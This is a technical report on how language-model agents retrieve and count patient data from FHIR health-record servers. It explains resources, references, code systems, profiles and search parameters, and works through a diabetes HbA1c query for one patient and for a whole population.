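# How AI agents query health records through FHIR, from one patient to whole populations

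## Health records, FHIR and language-model agents

Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR, pronounced "fire") is a standard for exchanging health records between computer systems. Hospitals, insurers and app makers use it to request parts of a patient's record over the web, such as a list of diagnoses or a blood test. Language models can now answer plain-English questions by requesting data from a FHIR server and reading what it returns. Most tests of this approach cover one patient at a time. Questions about thousands of patients are harder, partly because of how hospitals keep their records.

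### Electronic health records

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient. It holds diagnoses, test results, medication orders, vital signs and clinicians' notes. People also use the term for the software that manages these files, which most hospitals buy from a vendor and adapt to their own wards and laboratories. Each vendor designs its own database, which is used day to day to retrieve one patient's record quickly.

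The same fact can therefore take several forms. HbA1c, or glycated haemoglobin, is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months, and doctors use it to monitor diabetes. An American laboratory might report a result as 9.0%, while a British one would report the same result as 75 mmol/mol. One hospital labels the test with a code from LOINC, an international catalogue of laboratory tests. Another uses a code its own laboratory created, and a third has the result only in a scanned letter from an outside clinic. A doctor at any of these hospitals can read the result, but a program that searches for the LOINC code will find it only at the first.

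Semantic interoperability, in which all parties understand the data identically, remains unsolved. *Interoperability in Healthcare* (Ionescu, Carbone and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for database researchers, attributes the problem to deeper causes than poor implementation, which often gets the blame. Vendors kept defining their own information models for the same concepts even after common standards arrived, and clinicians use terms in ways that depend on local habits and workflow. Standards provide what the tutorial calls "plumbing", carrying data from one system to another without guaranteeing that the receiver interprets it as the sender did. For example, two hospitals can run faultless FHIR servers and still use different codes and units for HbA1c. The tutorial also claims that more standards brought more fragmentation, but that is harder to establish.

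### What FHIR standardises

Health Level Seven International (HL7) publishes FHIR. HL7 Europe describes it as a not-for-profit standards developer, founded in 1987 and accredited by the American National Standards Institute. HL7's earlier standards moved health data as messages between hospital systems or as whole clinical documents. In August 2011, Grahame Grieve, an Australian specialist in health data standards, posted a draft of a simpler design on a personal blog. HL7 took on the project the following month and published a first version for trial use in 2014.

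FHIR specifies the format of the data and the web interface for requesting it. It divides a record into small linked documents called resources. Each resource has a type defined by HL7, such as Patient, Observation (a measurement or finding) or MedicationRequest (an order for a drug). Other types cover allergies, procedures, appointments, insurance claims and more. Systems usually exchange resources as JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text format that pairs names with values. For example, part of a test result might read `"value": 9.4, "unit": "%"`.

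FHIR's interface is an API (application programming interface), a set of requests that one program accepts from another. It runs over the same protocol as ordinary web pages. Every resource has its own address, and a program can request a resource by that address or search with filters, such as a patient and a test code. The server, the program that provides access to the hospital's data, sends back JSON. Software that works with one hospital's FHIR server can send the same request to another hospital's server, but the answer may be less useful if the hospitals fill in the fields differently.

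FHIR has spread widely, partly because governments have pushed it. In 2020 the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services required many health insurers to offer FHIR APIs. An international survey by HL7 and the software company Firely drew 82 participants from 52 countries, and over 70% of the countries reported active use of FHIR for at least a few national purposes, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey Highlights FHIR Momentum, Ongoing Implementation Challenges* (2025). The 2026 edition had 101 respondents in 63 countries, according to Ardon Toonstra of Firely. These surveys rely on one or two experts per country, so they show fairly well where FHIR is in use but are a poor measure of how much clinical data people can access through it.

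### FHIR versions

HL7 revises FHIR in numbered releases, and a program written for one release can fail with another. Release 4 (R4), from 2019, matters most in practice. It was the first release with "normative" content, meaning parts that HL7 will change only rarely and within tight limits. HL7 Norge, HL7's Norwegian affiliate, recommends R4 and says it became the standard for production systems (*FHIR versjoner*, 2025). Most benchmarks for language-model agents also use R4 data.

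Release 5 (R5) followed in March 2023. It added resource types and better support for population-level data, but HL7 Norge also points to its many breaking changes, which stop existing software from working. In an R4 medication order, for example, the drug's name is either in the field `medicationCodeableConcept` or in a record that `medicationReference` links to. R5 merges the two fields into one called `medication`, so a program that looks for the old names finds no drug.

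The United States is largely skipping R5. US Core, the rules on which much American health software and regulation is based, will go straight from R4 to R6, according to *FHIR Versions* (2026), a guide from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. US Core will not support R6 before 2028, and MITRE expects R4 to remain the main American version through 2030. The European Health Data Space, the European Union's framework for sharing health data, so far names only R4, according to *FHIR R6 Workshop im Juni* (2026), notes from a June workshop held by Germany's digital health agency, gematik. One participant, Axel Biernat, objected that R4 alone cannot represent medication data and suggested the interim release R4B as a stepping stone.

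HL7 had not published Release 6 (R6) by early December 2026. R6 reached its second full ballot, a formal vote on the whole text, in the middle of the year. HL7's *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)* (2026), built on 17 July, still lists R5 as the current version, and in the accompanying notes HL7 tells voters that another ballot is certain to follow. Participants in the gematik workshop heard that the next ballot would take place in 2027, with a release at the end of that year or early in 2028 at best. HL7's online list of versions includes an "R6 Final Version", but that entry was already there in July, so it does not show that R6 has been published. HL7's *ValueSet FHIR-version* (2026) shows that the working text was still labelled a snapshot on 25 November, and HL7 (2026) had announced no publication on its blog by 2 December.

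R4 is the sensible target for anyone building an agent now, and part of that work should remain usable in R6. The ballot rules forbid R6 from breaking anything that was already normative in R4, including Patient and Observation, the resources used to answer a question about a blood test. The resources for diagnoses and medication orders had only the less settled "trial use" status in R4, so R6 may still change them. At the German workshop, an early analysis by the national association of statutory health insurance physicians suggested that migration would be manageable, although breaking changes looked unavoidable.

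### Language models as agents

A language model reads text and generates a continuation. Training on enormous amounts of text enables it to answer questions and write programs. The model handles text in units called tokens. This report uses the term "model token" because FHIR search has an unrelated "token". A common English word takes one or two model tokens, but a fact in JSON takes many more because it includes field names, punctuation and long identifiers. The context window is the most text the model can read at once, and it has to hold the instructions, the question, any fetched data and the model's own working.

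A language model on its own has no connection to a hospital's database. Developers give it one by describing a set of tools in its instructions, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to offer tools and data to language models. The model makes a tool call by writing a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. Ordinary software then runs the call and adds the result to the model's context window. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading their results before it answers.

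Suppose a doctor asks an agent about a patient's HbA1c. The model writes a call to a search tool, with the patient's identifier and the code for the test. The surrounding software turns the call into a FHIR request and sends it to the server, which returns the matching Observation resources. The model reads the dates and values, then answers or makes another call. It might search again if the first search returned nothing, since the hospital may use a different code. In the simplest agents, everything the server returns goes into the context window, including data irrelevant to the question.

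HL7 has made a related point about AI in general, that any digital tool is limited by the data it can reach and by its ability to make sense of that data. For a simple agent of this kind, the two limits conflict, because reaching more data means giving the model more text, which can exceed its context window.

Real records are sensitive, so much of the testing relies on artificial or de-identified data. Synthea is an open-source program that generates medical histories for invented patients and can export them as FHIR resources. MIMIC-IV on FHIR contains de-identified hospital records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, converted to FHIR. A demo with 100 patients is openly available.

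### One question at two scales

A doctor with a patient in the room might ask:

*Was this patient's latest HbA1c over 9%?*

The manager of a diabetes programme might ask:

*How many adults with type 2 diabetes have a latest HbA1c over 9% and no active insulin order?*

Both are ordinary questions. An HbA1c above 9% is a common marker of poorly controlled diabetes, and a patient above that level who is not on insulin may need a change of treatment. The questions are worded so similarly that the population question can look like the one-patient question repeated for many patients.

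The one-patient question has its own difficulties. The agent has to recognise the test under whatever code the hospital uses, notice if the unit is mmol/mol, and decide whether "latest" refers to the day of the blood draw or the day the laboratory released the result. But there are few results to read. Someone with diabetes who has had two tests a year for ten years has 20 results, and a model can read them all and pick out the most recent. The doctor can check the answer against the chart in a few seconds.

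The population question doesn't come with a list of patients, so the agent first has to find them, which means deciding what counts as type 2 diabetes in the data. A diagnosis code is the obvious sign, but there are many such codes, and some people with the disease have a prescription for a diabetes drug and no coded diagnosis. If 20,000 patients have 20 HbA1c results each, the server holds 400,000 results, far too many to give a model as JSON. The number the manager wants is also not in any record, so something has to compute it.

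The logic is also less forgiving. Imagine a hospital with just four adults who have type 2 diabetes:

| Patient | HbA1c results | Active insulin order | Belongs in the count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8% in February, 7.4% in September | No | No |
| B | 8.1% in January, 9.6% in August | No | Yes |
| C | 9.9% in June | Yes | No |
| D | None on record | No | No, on a literal reading |

The correct count is one. "Latest" refers to each patient's latest result, so the agent has to find that result for every patient before comparing it with 9%. If it takes the natural shortcut of asking the server for every HbA1c result over 9% and then removing the patients on insulin, it gets two, because patient A had a high result in February and has since improved. With one patient, a model can easily find the latest result by reading down a short list. Over a population, this becomes a separate operation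 on the data, and doing the steps in the wrong order produces a plausible number with no error message.

"No active insulin order" raises a different difficulty because it concerns something missing. One order is enough to show that patient C is on insulin, but to establish that patient B is not, the agent has to know every product that counts as insulin and search all of B's orders for them. Even then, an empty result is ambiguous, because another clinic may have prescribed insulin that doesn't appear on this hospital's server. The doctor can ask the patient, but the manager sees only a total, which doesn't distinguish patients who take no insulin from those whose orders are recorded elsewhere.

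Whether to count patient D depends on the definition used. D has no HbA1c on record, so a count based on latest results leaves D out, although the manager may especially want to find patients with diabetes whom nobody has tested. The American quality measure for poor diabetes control counts patients like D together with those above 9%. The manager's question doesn't specify which rule to use, so the agent has to ask, or choose a rule and state it.

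## How FHIR resources and references are structured

Patient B, at the imaginary hospital with four diabetic adults, had an HbA1c of 9.6% in August. A FHIR server might hold that result as this Observation:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Observation",
  "id": "hba1c-b-2",
  "status": "final",
  "code": {
    "coding": [
      {
        "system": "LOINC",
        "code": "4548-4",
        "display": "Hemoglobin A1c/Hemoglobin.total in Blood"
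      }
    ],
    "text": "HbA1c"
  },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/b" },
  "encounter": { "reference": "Encounter/clinic-7" },
  "effectiveDateTime": "2026-08-12",
  "valueQuantity": { "value": 9.6, "unit": "%" }
}
```

In a real record, `system` contains a URL that identifies LOINC instead of the plain name. The resource type and `id` form the resource's address on its server, `Observation/hba1c-b-2`. The `subject` field links to the patient, and `encounter` links to an Encounter, which can be any contact between a patient and a healthcare provider, including a long stay on a ward.

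HL7's *Resource Observation*, the R4 definition, requires only `status` and `code`, so an Observation with no patient, date or value is still valid FHIR. A status of "preliminary" means the result may still change, and "entered-in-error" means the record was a mistake and should not be counted.

The `effectiveDateTime` field gives the clinically relevant time, which for a blood test is normally when the blood was drawn. An optional field, `issued`, gives the time the laboratory made the result available. The two fields can put results in a different order, so the "latest" result can depend on which one is used.

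The name `valueQuantity` shows that the value is a number with a unit. R4 allows 11 formats for a value, each with its own field name. A hospital that stores the result as the text "9.6 %" puts it in `valueString`, so a program that reads only `valueQuantity` will miss it. If a result is below a laboratory's detection limit of 2.0 mmol/L, HL7 recommends storing the value 2.0 with a separate "less than" sign. A program that ignores the sign would misread the result as exactly 2.0 mmol/L.

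Some Observations hold several values. A blood pressure reading usually stores its systolic and diastolic values in two components and has no value at the top level. A laboratory panel is often a parent Observation that links to a separate Observation for each test.

The `subject` is usually the person measured, but a fetal heart rate can sit in the mother's record, with the mother as `subject` and the fetus in the `focus` field. A program that ignores `focus` would attribute the baby's heart rate to the mother. In the R6 ballot text, HL7 now flags `focus` as a "modifier", its term for a field that can change the meaning of the rest of the resource.

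### Coded concepts and value sets

The `code` field in the example has the FHIR type CodeableConcept, which contains a list of codings and an optional `text`. Each coding has a code, the code system it comes from, and a display name for human readers. Programs should match on the system and code together, because two systems can use the same code for unrelated things.

One concept can have several codings. In HL7's example of a negative chlamydia test, the result has both an international code, 260385009, and the laboratory's own code, NEG. A hospital can also supply only text, which a search by code will not find.

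Three code systems come up often in American FHIR data:

- LOINC, which covers tests and measurements, is very specific, with one code for oxygen saturation in blood and another for oxygen saturation in arterial blood measured by pulse oximetry. HbA1c also has several codes, partly because laboratories use different methods.
- SNOMED CT is a much broader clinical vocabulary that covers diagnoses, findings, procedures and parts of the body. It arranges concepts in a hierarchy, so software can work out that type 2 diabetes is a kind of diabetes.
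- RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine, gives standard names and codes to drugs sold in the United States.

Other countries use a different mix of code systems. The German COVID-19 project described in *Interoperable, Domain-Specific Extensions for the German Corona Consensus (GECCO)* used LOINC for observations and SNOMED CT for general concepts, but the German version of ICD-10 for diagnoses and ATC, another international system, for drugs. An agent that searches for insulin by its RxNorm code would find nothing in such data.

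A value set is a list of codes that together stand for one clinical idea. The diabetes manager needs one for type 2 diabetes and another that covers all insulin products. HL7 also uses value sets to control which codes hospitals may put in a field, with four levels of strictness. A "required" value set allows no other codes. An "extensible" one allows others only if nothing on the list fits. A "preferred" one is a recommendation, and an "example" one is only an illustration.

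In FHIR R4, the `status` of an Observation must come from a required value set, but HL7 offers LOINC only as an example for `code`. A hospital that labels HbA1c with its own laboratory's code therefore still follows the standard.

### References

A reference is a field in one resource that points to another. HL7 allows four main forms:

| Form | What the reference contains | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
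| Relative | `Patient/b` | Both resources are on the same server |
| Absolute | The server's full web address, followed by `Patient/b` | The target is on another server |
| By identifier | An official number, such as a national patient number | The sender doesn't know the target's address |
| Contained | `#p1`, the label of a small resource inside the same document | The target can't be properly identified |

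Relative references are short, but they depend on where the resource is stored. If a hospital copies patient B's record to a research server, the copy gets a new address, according to developer documentation from athenahealth, an American health software company. The copied Observation may then point to the wrong place unless someone updates its reference.

References by identifier came later. Health Intersections' *Call for comments* (2016), on Grieve's blog, put the idea to FHIR developers and warned that it was a significant change. These references suit systems that have a patient's identifier but not the location of the Patient resource. For example, a profile from North West Genomics, an English regional testing service, identifies the subject of an Observation by NHS number. But HL7 doesn't expect servers to turn such a number into an address, and searches that follow references don't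 work with references of this kind.

Contained resources hold information that is too incomplete to be a separate resource. Suppose an older system sends a diagnosis with only the doctor's name. Two doctors may share that name, so the receiving software can't safely create a separate Practitioner resource. Instead, it puts a small Practitioner resource inside the diagnosis, where it has no address of its own. A reference can also be just a display name, with no link to follow.

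All references run in one direction. An Observation points to its Patient, but the Patient resource has no list of Observations, so adding a result doesn't require editing the Patient. To find patient B's results, a program has to ask the server for Observations whose `subject` is `Patient/b`.

A program can't assume that linked resources belong to the same patient. If a Procedure names patient B as its subject and gives a Condition as its reason, the Condition normally belongs to B too. But HL7 has no automatic rule requiring this, so the program has to check the Condition's own `subject`.

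### One hospital stay as a graph

Because resources point to one another, a patient's record forms a directed graph, a network in which every link has a direction. Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, illustrate this with a patient who arrives at an emergency department and is later admitted. On the ward, a doctor orders 40 mg of furosemide, a drug that helps the body get rid of excess fluid. In simplified form, the links look like this:

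```
Encounter (emergency)
    subject             --> Patient

Condition (diagnosis)
    subject             --> Patient
    encounter           --> Encounter (emergency)

Procedure (vital signs check)
    subject             --> Patient
    encounter           --> Encounter (emergency)

Observation (heart rate)
    subject             --> Patient
    encounter           --> Encounter (emergency)
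    partOf              --> Procedure

Encounter (ward)
    subject             --> Patient

MedicationRequest (40 mg)
    subject             --> Patient
    encounter           --> Encounter (ward)
    medicationReference --> Medication (furosemide)
```

Suppose a doctor asks which drugs the patient was prescribed on the ward. The agent starts at the ward Encounter and searches for every MedicationRequest that refers to it, following those references backwards. It then follows each `medicationReference` forwards to a Medication to get the drug's name. The agent needs both resources because the MedicationRequest gives the dose and the patient, but the drug's name is only in the Medication, which doesn't identify the patient.

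The Medication has no link to the patient because it describes a product, and thousands of orders may point to the same one. HL7's *Resource Medication* places it outside every "compartment", a group of resources tied to one patient, visit or other entity. An agent therefore can't ask for patient B's Medications directly. It has to fetch B's orders and follow their references, a step agents often get wrong.

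### Drug orders and doses

An R4 order has two possible fields for the drug, so these fragments could describe the same prescription:

```json
"medicationCodeableConcept": { "text": "Insulin glargine" }
```

```json
"medicationReference": { "reference": "Medication/m17" }
```

HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest* requires every medication order either to contain the drug's details or to point to a separate Medication resource, and one hospital's data can include both kinds of order. In the hospital stay that Knorr and colleagues illustrate, one of the three orders contains the details and the other two point to a Medication.

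The diabetes manager's count should leave out patient C, who takes insulin. But if C's order uses `medicationReference` and the program checks only `medicationCodeableConcept`, it will miss the insulin and include C, raising the total from one to two.

The drug code can also vary. It might identify a substance, such as insulin glargine, or a particular product containing it. Working notes from SNOMED International's *Medication Resource* include the question of whether FHIR should distinguish between them. A value set that lists only substances will miss orders coded as products unless the software can link products to their substances.

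FHIR also separates the order from what happens afterwards:

| Resource | What it records |
|---|---|
| MedicationRequest | A clinician orders a drug |
| MedicationDispense | A pharmacy supplies it |
| MedicationAdministration | The patient takes or receives a dose |
| MedicationStatement | Someone reports that the patient takes, or has taken, the drug |

To confirm that a patient received insulin, an agent needs a MedicationAdministration, because a MedicationRequest doesn't prove that anyone gave the drug. The agent also has to check the status, since HL7's *Resource MedicationAdministration* allows "not-done" for a dose the patient never received. A MedicationRequest links to the hospital stay through `encounter`, but a MedicationAdministration links to it through `context`.

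The manager asked about active insulin orders, so MedicationRequest is the right resource to search. Besides filtering for the status "active", the program has to check two other fields. The `intent` field separates real orders from proposals and plans, and `doNotPerform`, when true, makes the request an instruction not to give the drug. A program that ignores `doNotPerform` could read "do not give insulin" as an insulin order. If patient B gets insulin from another clinic, it may be recorded only in a MedicationStatement, which a search of orders won't find.

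### Profiles and extensions

The base standard leaves many choices open, and profiles settle some of them. A profile is a published set of rules that narrows a resource type for one country, project or use. It can make an optional field mandatory, forbid a field, or require a particular value set. Publishers usually collect related profiles in an implementation guide, such as US Core.

A draft Observation profile from Te Whatu Ora, New Zealand's national health agency, requires an identifier, a category and an effective time, all of which are optional in base R4. It also forbids `partOf`, the field that connects the heart rate to the Procedure in the hospital stay above. An agent that relies on that link would fail on data that follows this profile.

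Profiles often build on one another. *MIMIC-IV on FHIR* converts MIMIC-IV's hospital records using its own profiles of R4 resources, which draw heavily on US Core. An agent tuned to that data learns the conventions of one American dataset as well as the general standard.

When FHIR has no field for something, developers can add one, called an extension, with its own identifier and definition. Extensions let a country record something that HL7 left out, but different groups can easily invent different extensions for the same thing. Mark Kramer, a researcher at MITRE, found 31 extensions for a patient's sex at birth on Simplifier, a website where developers share FHIR definitions. A program written for one of them would miss the patient's sex at birth in records that use another.

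*FHIR "Profiliferation"* (Kramer, 2022) surveyed 2,931 profiles in 125 implementation guides from 11 countries. Observation profiles and extensions made up almost half of the total. HL7 had aimed for the base standard to supply about 80% of the data elements people need, leaving 20% to local additions. Kramer estimated that the split was closer to 65% and 35%.

Observation also showed the most visible variation in practice. Its components are meant for measurements that belong together, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, but Kramer found guides that used them for methods, follow-up actions and the circumstances of a test. Kramer suggested that either the design was poor or its users lacked guidance.

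The survey is good evidence that the rules vary, but it examined published guides, not patients' records. Actual data could be more uniform if most hospitals follow a few popular guides, or messier if they fill in optional fields unevenly. The survey also dates from early 2022. A later HL7 project proposal, *PSS 2154*, reported more than 8,000 Observation profiles, many of which seemed redundant.

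### The same finding at two hospitals

Imagine that a doctor presses on a patient's abdomen and it hurts. HL7 lists four reasonable ways to record this as an Observation:

| `code` | Value |
|---|---|
| Examination | Abdomen tender |
| Abdominal examination | Tenderness |
| Abdominal tenderness | True |
| Abdominal tenderness | No value |

Suppose Northside Hospital records the code "examination" with the value "abdomen tender", while Southside Hospital records the code "abdominal tenderness" with no value. A search for the abdominal tenderness code finds only the patient at Southside. To find both patients, a program has to search for both codes. It also has to check the value in Northside's records, because "examination" matches every other examination there, and accept Southside's records without a value.

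The problem is worse if a third hospital records the code "abdominal tenderness" with a value of true or false. A program that only counts the code, which is safe at Southside, would include patients whose doctors found no tenderness. HL7 acknowledges that unrestricted use of these alternatives makes data hard to interpret safely, and lets national and local profiles pick one.

FHIR leaves so much open because hospitals already have decades of data in their own formats. If it had required LOINC for every test, a hospital would have had to translate its whole laboratory catalogue before sharing any results. Instead, the hospital can start with its local codes and add LOINC later. Among HL7's earlier standards, version 2 allowed uncontrolled variation and version 3 was too rigid, according to *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack*, a comparison of HL7 standards. Knorr and colleagues call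 FHIR's flexibility essential for adoption. That is plausible, although government mandates also played a large part and nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

Before counting patients on insulin, whoever queries the data needs to know which drug codes each hospital uses, whether its orders record the drug directly or reference it, and which extensions or profiles apply. The published profile helps, but the records may not follow it. HL7's *Physical Activity Implementation Guide* warns that a system may hold relevant data that doesn't comply with the guide, and that searches by category may miss it. The safest approach is to look at some real records from each site before writing the query.

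## What FHIR search can and cannot ask

A FHIR search is a web request that names a resource type and a set of filters. To get patient B's HbA1c results, a program could send this:

```
GET /Observation?patient=b&code=LOINC|4548-4
```

`Observation` is the type of resource to return, and the two filters after the question mark are search parameters. The server returns a Bundle, the FHIR container for a set of resources, with every Observation that matches both filters. `LOINC` again stands in for the full URL. A program can also send the filters in the body of a POST request, which suits long lists of codes and keeps patient details out of the web address.

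Search parameters don't correspond exactly to fields. For Observations, the `date` parameter covers the clinically relevant time, but R4 has no standard parameter for `issued`, the time the result was released. A program that defines "latest" by `issued` therefore has to fetch the results and sort them itself.

### Parameter types and prefixes

Each parameter has a type, which determines how the server compares values. HL7 defines nine types in R4, and these seven matter most for clinical questions:

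| Type | What it searches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Codes, identifiers, true/false values | `gender=female` |
| String | Text such as names | `family=garcia` |
| Date | Dates, times and periods | `date=ge2026-01-01` |
| Number | Plain numbers | `probability=gt0.8` |
| Quantity | Numbers with units | `value-quantity=gt9` |
| Reference | Links to other resources | `patient=b` |
| Composite | Values that belong together | `code-value-quantity=4548-4$gt9` |

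Token searches match codes literally. A search for the general SNOMED CT code for type 2 diabetes misses a patient whose record has only the narrower code for type 2 diabetes with kidney disease. String searches ignore capitals and accents and match the start of the text, so `given=eve` finds both Eve and Evelyn.

A two-letter prefix turns a date, number or quantity filter into a comparison. `gt` and `lt` mean greater than and less than, while `ge` and `le` also accept the boundary itself. FHIR treats dates as ranges, so a hospital stay from 28 December 2025 to 4 January 2026 matches `date=ge2026-01-01` because part of it falls in 2026. To exclude stays that began before 2026, a program needs the "starts after" prefix, as in `date=sa2025-12-31`.

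The search `value-quantity=gt9` matches any number above 9, whatever its unit. At a hospital that reports HbA1c in mmol/mol, a healthy result of 35 matches, so nearly every patient would seem to have poorly controlled diabetes. Adding the unit to the request solves this, but the search then finds only results in that unit.

HL7 also lets servers convert units before comparing values. That works for milligrams and grams but would go wrong for HbA1c. Plain arithmetic turns 75 mmol/mol into 7.5% instead of 9.0%, because the two scales have different calibrations. On a server that doesn't convert, one request can give a threshold for each unit:

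```
value-quantity=gt9||%,gt75||mmol/mol
```

The comma means "or", and a real request would encode the percent sign.

Composite parameters test related values together. If a program searches for diastolic blood pressure above 90 by filtering separately for the diastolic code and for a component value above 90, a healthy reading of 118/76 matches, because the diastolic component has the right code and the systolic component has a value above 90. The composite `component-code-value-quantity=8462-4$gt90` requires the code and the value to be in the same component.

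### Modifiers and value sets

A modifier is a suffix that changes how a parameter works. These are the most useful ones for clinical data:

| Modifier | What it finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `:in` | Codes that belong to a value set | `code:in=[value set]` |
| `:below` | A code and all narrower codes | `code:below=44054006` |
| `:text` | Matching text labels | `code:text=hba1c` |
| `:not` | Resources without a given code | `gender:not=male` |
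| `:missing` | Resources with no value | `birthdate:missing=true` |

The diabetes manager could use `:in` with a value set for type 2 diabetes, or `:below` with the general SNOMED CT code, 44054006. But most servers accept only value sets they already hold, and some don't support these modifiers. Azure Health Data Services, a cloud service that includes a FHIR server, supports neither `:in` nor `:below` for codes, according to Microsoft. A program using it has to find every code in the value set and list them all in the request.

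The `:not` modifier can return more than people expect, as when `gender:not=male` finds patients with no recorded gender as well as women. Composite parameters don't accept modifiers, so a search for HbA1c results over 9% can't combine a value set of HbA1c codes with the threshold in one composite. It has to repeat the threshold for each code, as in `code-value-quantity=4548-4$gt9,17856-6$gt9`.

### AND and OR

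An ampersand between parameters means AND, and a comma between values means OR. `status=final,amended&patient=b` finds patient B's results that are either final or amended.

A comma means OR between values of a single parameter, but basic search has no way to write OR between different parameters. HL7 illustrates the safety risk with a search for active allergies. `clinical-status=active` leaves out allergies with no recorded status, some of which may be dangerous. The program must run a second search with `clinical-status:missing=true` to find them, because no allergy can match both filters in one request, so the result would always be empty.

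A program can send the two searches together in a batch, but each runs independently, so the second search can't retrieve results for the patients found by the first.

HL7 also defines `_filter`, a parameter with its own small query language for more complicated logic, but support is patchy. Azure doesn't offer it, and *JPA Server Search*, part of the documentation for the popular open-source server HAPI FHIR, describes it as only partially implemented. Health Samurai's *FHIR search* documents it for that company's server.

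### Searching across references

A chained search filters resources by a property of a resource they point to. This request finds HbA1c results for people who were adults on 5 December 2026:

```
GET /Observation?code=LOINC|4548-4&patient.birthdate=le2008-12-05
```

At the full stop, the server follows each Observation's reference to its Patient and checks the birth date there. The program doesn't need a separate search for adults, but the database does more work. HAPI FHIR has to join two indexes to answer a chained search. Administrators can build a combined index to speed it up, but that index can go out of date. If it contains patients' names and a patient changes their name, searches keep using the old name until the server reindexes the affected resources.

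Searching for drug orders often requires a chained search. In R4, `MedicationRequest?code=...` finds orders that contain the drug's code, while the chained search `MedicationRequest?medication.code=...` finds orders that point to a separate Medication resource. If a hospital uses both kinds of order, an agent has to run both searches.

Even one vendor's products can record drug orders differently. In Oracle's Health AI Application Suite, an order for a single-ingredient drug links to a separate Medication resource, whereas Oracle's Health Millennium Platform puts the drug's code directly in the order (Oracle, 2026). An insulin search written for one would probably find nothing on the other.

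Reverse chaining works in the opposite direction. It selects resources by the properties of other resources that point to them, using the parameter `_has`:

```
GET /Patient?_has:Observation:patient:code=4548-4
```

This returns patients with at least one Observation that has the code 4548-4. The middle part, `patient`, is the reference that connects the Observation to the Patient.

The manager could try to find poorly controlled diabetes like this, with the request split over several lines for readability:

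```
GET /Patient?birthdate=le2008-12-05
  &_has:Condition:patient:code=44054006
  &_has:Observation:patient:code-value-quantity=4548-4$gt9
```

At the imaginary hospital with four diabetic adults, the server returns patients A, B and C, although only B should match. Patient A appears because of the old high result, and patient C appears because the request doesn't filter on insulin.

The search is still a useful first step. Anyone whose latest HbA1c is over 9% has at least one result over 9%, so the list contains everyone the manager wants, as long as the codes and units are right. The program can then check the latest result and the insulin orders for three patients instead of four. At a real hospital, the search could rule out thousands of patients.

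`_has` can't express "no active insulin order". Adding `:not` to the drug code finds patients with at least one order for something other than insulin, which would include patient C if C also takes metformin. HL7 says modifiers aren't intended for reverse chains anyway. Microsoft's own parameter, `_not-referenced`, can find patients with no medication orders at all, but that would exclude a patient who takes only metformin. The practical solution is to find the patients who do have an active insulin order and subtract them.

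### Returning related resources

A search normally returns only the type of resource it asks for. `_include` adds the resources that the matches point to, and `_revinclude` adds resources that point to the matches. For example:

```
GET /MedicationRequest?patient=b&status=active
  &_include=MedicationRequest:medication
```

This returns patient B's active orders and any separate Medication resources they point to, so an agent gets the drugs' names without another request. The server labels each entry in the Bundle as a "match" or an "include". If the server can't find a linked resource, perhaps because the resource is on another server, it leaves it out without an error.

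`_has` and `_revinclude` are easy to confuse. `_has` filters which patients the server returns, while `_revinclude` adds data about them. If a program uses `_has` to find patients with an HbA1c result and adds `_revinclude=Observation:patient`, it gets all of those patients' Observations, including every blood pressure reading. Asking the server to follow every kind of link, repeatedly, can return a patient's full record or more.

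### Sorting, counting and paging

Another group of parameters controls what comes back:

| Parameter | Effect |
|---|---|
| `_elements` | Returns only the listed top-level fields |
| `_summary=count` | Returns the number of matches and no resources |
| `_total` | Asks for an accurate total, an estimate or none |
| `_sort` | Orders the matches, with a minus sign for descending |
| `_count` | Sets the maximum number of matches per page |

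`_elements` can greatly reduce the text a model has to read, but it can also omit important fields. A program that requests only the drug and the patient may not receive `doNotPerform`, which reverses an order's meaning. In R4, HL7 leaves it to the program to request such fields. R4 also has no standard search parameter for `doNotPerform`, so the program has to fetch the field and check it.

`_summary=count` is the most efficient way to get a count, but it counts resources of the type in the request. A search for HbA1c results over 9% counts a patient with three high results three times. To count patients, the request has to search for Patient resources. `_count` returns a count only when its value is 0, which has the same effect as `_summary=count`.

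The doctor's question about one patient's latest HbA1c needs just two of these parameters:

```
GET /Observation?patient=a&code=LOINC|4548-4&_sort=-date&_count=1
```

The server sorts patient A's results from newest to oldest and returns the first, 7.4% from September. The model can then compare it with 9%.

The program has to get the latest result first and check the threshold afterwards, because a search that includes the threshold can return an older result. HL7 specifies that the server applies all the filters, sorts the matches, divides them into pages, and then adds the included resources to each page. With `value-quantity=gt9` in the request, the server removes the 7.4% result before it sorts, and returns the 9.8% from February as the "latest".

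This approach doesn't extend to a whole population. Without a patient in the request, `_sort=-date&_count=1` returns only the most recent HbA1c result in the hospital, not one result per patient.

When the matches don't fit on one page, the Bundle contains a link to the next page. The program follows these links one by one until there are none left, which is slow when there are many results. The data can also change in the meantime, and HL7 lets each server handle that in its own way.

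Servers limit the size of a page. Microsoft and Oracle publish these limits:

| Server | Default page | Maximum page | If a program asks for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Health Data Services | 10 | 1,000 | Returns 1,000 with a warning |
| Oracle Health AI Application Suite | 50 | 1,000 | Shows the limit it applied |
| Oracle Health Millennium Platform | Varies by resource | Varies by resource | Doesn't always show the limit |

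A program that reads only the first page from Azure could therefore get just 10 of patient B's 20 HbA1c results. Included resources can also make pages much bigger than expected, because `_count` applies only to matches. A page of 10 patients with `_revinclude` might contain thousands of Observations, and the same Medication can appear on multiple pages.

Azure has a separate limit for included resources, which Microsoft gives as 1,000 per response with a link to the rest, although Microsoft's *FHIR search examples* gives 100. In Microsoft's example, that link has a different label from the link to the next page, so a program that only looks for "next" could miss some included resources.

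### What a server supports

HL7 requires servers to support only one of the standard filters, `_id`, which finds a resource by its identifier. Each server publishes a CapabilityStatement, normally at the address `/metadata`. This resource lists the features the server supports, including the search parameters it accepts for each resource type. An agent can read it before writing a search.

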